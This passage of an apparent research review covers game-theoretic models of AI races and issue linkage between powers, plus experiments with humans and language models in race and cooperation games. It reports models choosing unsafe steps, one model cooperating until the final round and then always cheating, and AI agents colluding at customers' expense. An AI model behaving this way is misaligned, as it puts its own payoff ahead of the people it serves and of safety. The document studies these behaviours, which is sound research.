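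In the first example, A could become less dependent on B's domain, perhaps by developing its own open-weight models or better defences against misuse of B's. If A's value from cooperation there fell from 4 to 1, its linked condition would become 7 ≤ 3·δ/(1 − δ), so A would need δ ≥ 0.70. B's threshold would remain 0.54, but A would break the agreement at any δ below 0.70. If A's value fell to zero, its threshold would be 0.78, higher than for an agreement on closed models alone.

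Self-reliance therefore protects A if B cuts it off, but it also makes A's promises less believable to B. The model suggests that any deal that relies on trading American-designed chips for Chinese minerals will weaken as both countries become more self-reliant.

### What a link puts at risk

A quarrel or a false alarm in any one domain can bring down an entire linked agreement. In an example from Thomas, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both nine times in 16, in only one six times, and in neither once. If they link the markets, it survives in both nine times in 16 and in neither the other seven times. The average number of surviving agreements falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. The risk of total collapse grows as more domains are linked. With five linked domains and a 5% chance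 of a false alarm in each, there is a 23% chance that everything collapses in a single period.

If heavy punishment follows only when something looks wrong in several domains at once, a party can cheat in one domain and blame bad luck. Thomas finds that when firms can see everything in one market but not in another, linking the two often doesn't make an agreement in the second easier to keep. The visible market looks bad only if a firm has cheated there, so a firm that cheats only in the other one escapes the heavier punishment. When bad results are frequent in the less visible market, linkage mainly spreads their effects to the visible one. In AI, inspectors might be able to count chip deliveries but not to tell whether a laboratory had run its safety tests honestly. Linking those two agreements could endanger the chip deal without doing much for the tests.

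Slow detection also weakens the threat of punishment. If detection takes two periods, the cheater collects its gain twice before losing anything, and the threshold becomes the square root of the original one. In the worked example it rises from 0.54 to 0.73 for the linked agreement and from 0.75 to 0.87 for the separate ones. Linkage loses most of its benefit if it slows checking, for example because inspectors have more domains to cover.

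Third powers can also make agreements harder to reach or keep. The United States could not offer China more of the most advanced chips without the cooperation of Taiwan and suppliers further up the chain. A third power can also weaken the punishment for cheating by selling the cheater what its partner now withholds. Like self-reliance, this reduces the cheater's losses. Even a competitor that takes no part in the dispute can reduce the value of an agreement. If developers elsewhere skip the tests and cut every v in the example by half, the linked agreement needs δ ≥ 0.70 and the separate ones need δ ≥ 0.86.

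A power that was not harmed by a breach could help keep an agreement by punishing the violator. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to include such third-party enforcement and links between domestic and international cooperation. Linking domestic and international agreements can strengthen both, but a breach at home may then end cooperation abroad. An AI agreement that relied on both governments and companies would face this risk if a government fell out with one of its country's developers.

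Tollison and Willett themselves emphasised that linkage also raises transaction costs, according to *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004). More ministries, experts and companies have to agree, and a dispute over one clause can delay the whole agreement.

### How people and firms behave

The experimental evidence is less encouraging than the theory. In *Multigame contact and cooperation* (2021), Montez, Laferrière and colleagues had 436 students play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, with either the same partner in both or a different partner in each. In both games, mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points a round more than mutual cheating. Cheating a cooperative partner earned 81 points more than cooperating in the "hard" game and 9 points more in the "easy" one. The theoretical thresholds for sustaining cooperation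 were therefore 0.52 in the hard game, 0.11 in the easy game and 0.38 when the two were linked.

After the third round, a computer ended the games at random, and δ was the probability of another round. When δ was 0.5, cooperation in the hard game should have been possible only with a single partner. Yet Montez and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between the two arrangements, at this or any other value of δ.

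The players did link the games. When δ was 0.5, players who had cooperated in both games and were then cheated in one stopped cooperating in both 25% of the time if they had a single partner, compared with 15% if they had two. Players with a single partner were also more likely to ignore the breach completely (30% compared with 17%). Linkage helped some pairs cooperate in both games but made cooperation in only one less likely, and the two effects cancelled out.

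A second experiment with 128 people let players see the result of the hard game before they chose in the easy one. A partner could now punish cheating immediately, which lowered the linked threshold to 0.06. Overall cooperation still did not rise. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory because the players had a much larger margin for cooperation than before.

Computer simulations by Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, supported linkage. Simulated players who learned from their payoffs cooperated more when they played two games with the same partner, and they tended to cooperate fully only if that partner had cooperated in both. But when 316 students in Britain played, those with two games cooperated less than those with one, even if they had the same partner in both. The difficulty of keeping track of two games may outweigh the stronger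 threat of punishment.

Unlike students playing anonymous partners for small sums, governments can ask for an explanation before retaliating and can write down in advance which breaches end which agreements. But their ministries may disagree about what counts as a breach, so the laboratory results are at least a reason not to assume that a stronger threat will produce more cooperation.

Evidence from real markets is more favourable, though not uniformly so. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2023), in *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, report that most earlier studies, in industries from airlines to cement, found weaker competition between firms that meet in several markets, but it is hard to show that the contact caused it. They estimate that for two food companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee, linking the markets could raise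 prices and profits by less than one percentage point. The effect is small partly because smaller competitors limit what the leaders can charge and partly because the two firms do not have clearly opposite advantages in the two markets, and both conditions matter for AI powers too.

### Keeping domains apart

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects cooperation and rivalry over advanced AI to continue side by side. Engineers, companies and regulators who work on commercial systems deal with one another directly on specific problems. Military and intelligence planners know their opponents mostly from a distance and think of them more abstractly. Max argues that trust built by the first group rarely spreads to the second, and that conflict spreads the other way mainly when political leaders decide to spread it, for instance through sanctions. If so, technical standards and safety research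 could progress during an arms race in military AI.

His main evidence is Casier's 2020 study of relations between the European Union and Russia, which found that trade, energy supplies and academic exchanges had continued despite years of political crisis. This separation from politics ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the European Union banned most imports of Russian coal and oil, and Russia cut most of its pipeline gas deliveries. The break came from deliberate political decisions, as Max's argument would predict, but the energy trade had survived only while leaders on both sides chose to leave it alone. American chip controls, which Max discusses, are another case of leaders turning a commercial domain into a security matter.

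Even so, some agreements are better left unlinked. Suppose two powers promise to warn each other about serious AI accidents, and each has g = 1 and v = 4. They will keep that promise at any δ from 0.2 upwards. If they tie it to a harder agreement on model releases, with g = 6 and v = 2 for both, they will keep the pair only if δ is at least 0.54. The link saves the harder agreement when δ is between 0.54 and 0.75, but when δ is between 0.2 and 0.54 it ends a warning system that would have survived alone. Neither power can measure the other's δ, so linking the agreements risks leaving both without warnings just when relations are at their worst. A similar risk arises when AI talks take place within trade talks, as the American and Chinese ones did in 2026, because a tariff dispute can interrupt both.

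## Race models: whether more developers means less safety

A *race model* is a mathematical model of developers who each gain from finishing first and can trade safety for speed. Economists and philosophers use such models to work out what developers would do without an enforceable agreement, and therefore how much an agreement would have to achieve. Most models imply that adding developers makes a disaster more likely. Their results vary much more on whether developers slow down when their shared danger grows.

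### The original model

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published as a report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

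A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake if

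s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. If enmity were 0.4, the first leader would choose 0.5 and the second would choose complete safety. Leads are measured in safety rather than time, so the runner-up could close a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of full safety.

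Enmity depends partly on what the winner does with its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose the pledge covers half the profits and firms consider the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, because the money goes to causes they only partly share. Enmity of 0.8 then falls to an effective 0.44, and the leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The weakness is enforcement, since a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

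### More teams and more information

Extra teams narrow the leader's average margin. With n teams the margin is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the largest possible difference in capability relative to what a team gains by dropping all precautions. Going from two teams to five therefore halves the margin. The effect on risk also depends on µ, because dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability at µ = 1, but only a fifth of it at µ = 5.

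The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams lowers the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win with five teams in the race than with fewer.

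Information also has a mixed effect, so the common summary that it makes races more dangerous is only partly right, even for this model. Complete ignorance is always safest, because no team then learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But if teams already know their own capability, revealing everyone else's can raise or lower the risk. At µ = 1, it lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%, because a leader that sees a comfortable margin can take precautions. At µ = 5, it raises the risk from 3% to 10%, because a strong leader that would have been careful may see a runner-up just behind it.

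### Why racing labs go faster than a common rule would let them

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several laboratories that choose their speed while their safety effort stays fixed. They pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power goes into capability research, but the share for safety is always 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out every laboratory's future profits. Going slower usually lowers the total hazard, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

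The central idea is a *hurdle*: the reduction in hazard that a laboratory requires before it accepts one more month of delay. A laboratory with a high hurdle goes fast. Gan builds the hurdle up in three steps:

1. Under a common rule, every laboratory moves at one pace, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. A month's delay then costs them only the wait for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The hurdle is 0.25%.
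2. A laboratory that delays by itself bears the whole cost of its own wait. If it is one of three, though, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three delay, and it ignores what this reduction is worth to the others. It therefore requires three times as much, or 0.75%. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*.
3. Arriving earlier also improves a laboratory's odds in a contest for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. For three laboratories, the contest adds another 7.5%.

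With N laboratories, the hurdle is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. For three laboratories this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
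| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures come from an illustrative calibration. Gan takes two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts κ until three racing laboratories choose the speed that produces them. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on those inputs.

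The results also depend heavily on the assumed values. Halving κ cuts the racing laboratories' research share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to the 95% maximum. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three laboratories drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. Racing is still much faster than the common rule in that case, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any of the numbers. The common rule is not an ideal policy, since it leaves out consumers' benefits from earlier AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

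The contest and the externality reinforce each other. Without the contest, the three laboratories would take 55 months and run a 12% risk. Without the externality, the risk would be 33%. With both, the risk is 75%, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

Better safety research reduces risk less than it otherwise would because the laboratories respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% after the laboratories sped up. For a similar reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord to slow the race. The accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, lets each company choose its own speed.

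### When total risk rises but each laboratory slows down

Gan's hurdles of 5.0%, 8.3% and 10.6% depend on the assumption that, at any given common pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many laboratories there are. Each new laboratory therefore takes over part of the existing hazard. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it is an odd way to model physical risk, because a fourth laboratory training its own dangerous systems would presumably add a new source of accidents.

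If each laboratory instead brings a fixed amount of hazard, research shares and total risk can move in opposite directions. With more rivals, each laboratory has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so the prize matters less compared with the business it would lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's formula for this case, the hurdle falls slightly, from 8.3% to 8.0%, when a fourth laboratory joins. Each laboratory then puts less into research, but there are four sources of hazard instead of three, so total hazard would fall only if each laboratory's own hazard dropped by more than a quarter. That does not happen in Gan's calibration, where total risk rises with every laboratory from the first to the fifth. Careful behaviour by each developer is therefore weak evidence that the industry is getting safer.

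Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. This is closer to breaking up an existing company than to adding a new one. The danger also rises in Gan's model, but there each new laboratory brings its own computing power, which resembles a new company entering the industry.

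Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, explains that a firm that drops out still suffers from a disaster caused by others, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they can also make it safer only when the number of firms is below that level, because firms then spend part of the resources on safety. Limiting computing power might therefore reduce safety when there are few developers.

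The models differ on what one developer can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times the business each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In his calibration, if one of the three almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

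In Gan's model, the race ends without any limit on speed if every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings. The laboratories then work from a shared frontier, so none can get ahead. The externality disappears as well. One laboratory's extra research adds as much hazard as before, but it brings that laboratory's own arrival forward by only a third as much, because the laboratory supplies a third of the shared effort. Each laboratory's hurdle falls back to 0.25% a month, and they slow to the pace of the common rule.

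Real releases fall well short of this. A delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, and laboratories keep some research private. Gan leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can also read what domestic ones publish. Publishing a model's weights also differs from publishing findings, because weights come out after training has finished and do not show a rival how to build the next model. China's lead in open-weight models is therefore no reason to expect the race to slow.

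### When developers can watch and respond

The developers in these models choose once, so they cannot react to one another during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed below that maximum. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The less capable firm adds no danger. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

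*Racing* means going at full speed forever. *Pacing* means that the firms keep level with the safety threshold. To reach that level, a leader may have to stop and wait until the threshold or its rival catches up, while the follower continues at full speed.

Suppose a unit of capability raises a firm's own rate of profit growth by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows faster by 0.5 and its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard of racing is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the danger and pacing cannot last. If its rival races regardless, a firm gives up more growth by pacing, 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore paces alone only if the hazard is above 1.

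When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both self-sustaining. Both firms would do better if they paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other is determined to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead is right at the safety threshold. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader waits. If the rival will race forever, the leader races, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and waiting is worth 0.3396, a difference of less than 2%.

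A leader far above the safety threshold does not wait, because the pause would be long, its existing system would remain dangerous throughout, and it would lose growth in the meantime. A leader that waits also loses its entire lead, since the follower races until the two are level. For a firm this loss is only financial, but an American government that saw its average lead of seven months over China as a security asset would probably find it much harder to accept.

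Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, six months after building it. If the firm secretly works at full speed while safety advances at half that speed, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing at once. Pacing therefore fails however short the delay is when the danger is low, survives only if the delay is short enough when the danger is moderate, and can survive any delay when the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators observe work inside the laboratories, which would make progress visible without sharing the work itself with competitors.

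This conclusion seems to contradict the warning about information in Armstrong and colleagues, but the models differ in what developers can do with that information. In a race where everyone chooses once, learning that a rival is close can only tempt the leader to cut corners. When developers can respond to each other, each can also see that the other is holding back, which makes it safer to do the same.

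In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so existing systems are safe. If two firms observe each other perfectly, the race ends no later than the first point at which a firm level with its rival would rather stop than go on alone while its rival's technology stayed the same. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same decision. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

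If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, this result can fail and both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain in the model. Distrust has a similar effect, because a firm that thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops will not stop either. When trust is moderate, better monitoring does not always help, because it also gives a firm less to lose by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

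### Whether a shared catastrophe slows anyone down

It seems natural that developers would hold back if a disaster might destroy them all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster may make no difference. Suppose an AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It is safe with probability p, deploying it costs I, and a disaster costs each side D. The two payoffs are

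Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it cancels out when the developer compares the two. Leading is better whenever pV is greater than I.

With p = 0.5, I = 10, V = 60 and D = 100, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50. If D rises to 1,000, they expect −480 and −500. Leading is better by 20 in both cases, although both sides would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to 120 when D is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000, so a worse disaster widens it.

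A developer that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger motive to race. If it believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4, leading adds an advantage of 0.1 × D, so its motive to race grows with its fear of disaster. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several American laboratories. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having them share the prize. As the follower's share approaches half, the size of prize needed to make a developer rush to deploy rises without limit.

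The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what a developer expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys immediately and just as unsafely. If waiting meant that neither side deployed, the payoff from waiting would be 0 instead of −50, and a developer expecting −30 from deployment would wait. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also already racing, and they stop because each expects the other to notice and stop too. Whether a rival would respond to restraint therefore probably matters more than the size of the catastrophe.

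Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider two states that can race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work, or pause to make it as safe as possible. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. Pausing only slows a state down, so a state with a large lead may pause and still win. Its choice then changes the chance of catastrophe, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares racing with pausing. If both states consider that harm great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

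If the states see less danger, they may both prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. If they see less danger still, both race, most readily when they are almost level. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier, and so does doubt that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that people see the danger as growing. This is indirect evidence about the governments that would have to pause, because their leaders might not risk falling behind even if the public is worried.

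In some models, the choice of payoffs determines whether more developers means less safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This definition leaves out catastrophe, so states inevitably cut safety to the minimum. *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, as do two recent race experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). That assumption fits a product failure that ruins one company, but not a loss of control over AI, which would harm everyone.

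### One race or several

None of these models lets one player lead in AI models while another leads in chips or robots. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a single capability score, and Fudenberg and Koh do the same for each firm. Gan's laboratories are identical. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national income into one gap between two states. *To regulate or not* models a race for supremacy in a single unnamed "domain X". *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) lets players have different positions in a network, but they all compete in the same race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as the two main actors, with no separate role for Taiwan or the Netherlands.

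The models therefore fit the American laboratories best. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI compete in the same domain, with similar products and mostly the same chip suppliers. For them, the finding that more close competitors raise the risk is worth taking seriously, even though nobody has tested it on real laboratories.

When powers lead different parts of AI, the omission could bias the results in either direction. A state that loses the race for the best model can still bargain for part of the gains if it makes the chips the winner needs, so losing harms it less. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower enmity. If enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4.

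When different powers lead different parts of AI, they also have another way to punish cheating. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can answer a secret sprint only by racing themselves, which exposes them to the same disaster. A power that controls a chokepoint could instead cut off the cheater's chips, which would slow the race. This threat works only if the cheater has no other supplier and has not yet stockpiled enough chips to finish.

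The same dependence can make a race worse. A state that expects its rival to build its own chips within a few years has a reason to race now, while its advantage lasts. The rival may speed up its AI development because it fears being cut off. A model with at least two domains, in which each lead can grow or shrink, could show which of these effects is stronger. The race models cover only one domain, and the repeated games behind issue linkage cover two but don't include a race that someone can win for good.

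## Experiments with people and AI models in races and shared dilemmas

In race models, developers work out which choice serves them best. Several experiments from 2026 tested how people and AI models behave when speed brings rewards but carries a risk, or when each player can benefit from the others' restraint. The games are much smaller than a real race, but they can show whether behaviour moves in the direction the theory predicts.

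### How people play the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through the research website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other person. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe steps also earned more points immediately. If both players chose the safe step, each earned 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe step, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe step, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6.

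The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could still suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe step. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who took three unsafe steps in nine rounds faced a 20% risk (60% × 3/9). Tied players each faced their own risk, and losers faced none.

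These rules make it very tempting to play unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe step wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players choose the unsafe step in every round, they tie and each face a much larger risk. Two players who always played safe for nine rounds would each get 59 points.

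| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Expected points each if both always play unsafe for nine rounds | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 7 | 56% |

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People chose the unsafe step as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The researchers later added the version with a 10% maximum risk. People played less safely in that version, but the difference of eight percentage points is small given how much the danger changed.

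In analyses that the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of an unsafe step was the rival's previous move. When players had just taken a safe step, their odds of taking an unsafe one next (the chance of an unsafe step divided by the chance of a safe one) were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just taken an unsafe step as if the rival had not.

The finding in the title, that players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe step more often, has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis controls for the player's choice in round one, and not significant (p = 0.11) if it doesn't. After taking an unsafe step, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to take another. This may be partly because unsafe steps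 are longer, so players who like them tend to be ahead. The idea that fear of falling behind leads to unsafe choices is therefore still a hypothesis, while the tendency to match a rival's last move fits decades of experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. In its main version, nearly all steps are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, but only 2% are unsafe when it is 90%. Real people responded far less sharply to changes in risk. The model fits their behavior best when success has very little influence on which strategies players copy.

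### How language models play the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, compares these people with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the unsafe step made up 17% of choices by OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, 22% by Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 Nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

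The models differed from people most in how little their play varied. People's opening rounds covered all 11 common patterns that the researchers identified, whereas 95% of GPT-5 Nano's games fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Opus 5 chose the unsafe step almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so hardly any of its games were close to its 33% average. It responded to the risk much more strongly than people did, while GPT-5 Nano barely responded to it.

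Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. An agent's behaviour in a race may therefore depend more on what its owner tells it than on which developer built it.

A model can also give a valid answer without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older Chinese model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but answered only 17% of the expected-payoff questions correctly. Today's frontier models are far more capable, so the result is mainly a reason to check that a model understands the game before calling its choice strategic.

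The study also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. Each model again played copies of itself.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5 Nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4 Nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined. However, this comparison does not test the prediction that more developers means less safety, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. If all n companies play safe, each earns 4/n − 1 points a round, which is 1 point with two companies, 0.33 with three, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. Any rise in unsafe play could therefore reflect the lower payoff for playing safe instead of the extra rivals.

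Position had no consistent effect either. Without instructions about risk, GPT-5 Nano chose the unsafe step 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When told to take risks, it chose the unsafe step 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. The researchers suspect the same mechanical effect as in the human data, since frequent unsafe steps put a company in the lead.

### Agents from different developers

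If different powers lead in different parts of AI, their agents will often have to deal with agents built by others to serve other interests, rather than only with copies of themselves. Research on such encounters is part of *cooperative AI*, a field that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). The field studies how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another, and how they can help people cooperate.

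Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents want the same outcome but fail to act together. In *conflict*, their goals differ and they fail to reach a bargain that would have left them all better off. In *collusion*, they cooperate when they shouldn't, for instance by keeping prices high at their customers' expense, which simple pricing algorithms have already learned to do without being told to.

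Models vary widely in how readily they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size does. But those two extremes compare a very small model with a large one. Larger models from different developers still differ, but by much less, with GPT-5.4 cooperating 48% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56%.

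The models also behaved differently when they knew the game was about to end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten, then never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini behaved as the theory of repeated games predicts a selfish player would, and this behaviour would be a problem for any agreement with a known end date.

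These results are better evidence of models' dispositions than of how leading models would act toward one another. Only 16 models, most of them cheaper ones, played one another, while the frontier models faced fixed strategies such as copying the other side's last move. Affonso's trial counts for the two parts also add up to more than the stated total, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

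### Which rules make them cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba play one another. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Then they changed the rules around the games. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

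| Rule | How it works | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, who see a player's recent record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, by a plan they know in advance | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

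Without any such rule, nearly all the models cheated nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six.

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and a full version of reputation can each sustain complete cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, cheating a cooperative partner gains 1 point, and mutual cooperation is worth 1 point more per round than mutual cheating. Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of another round is at least 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The actual chance was 0.8, so the shortfall under repetition came from how the models played rather than from weak incentives.

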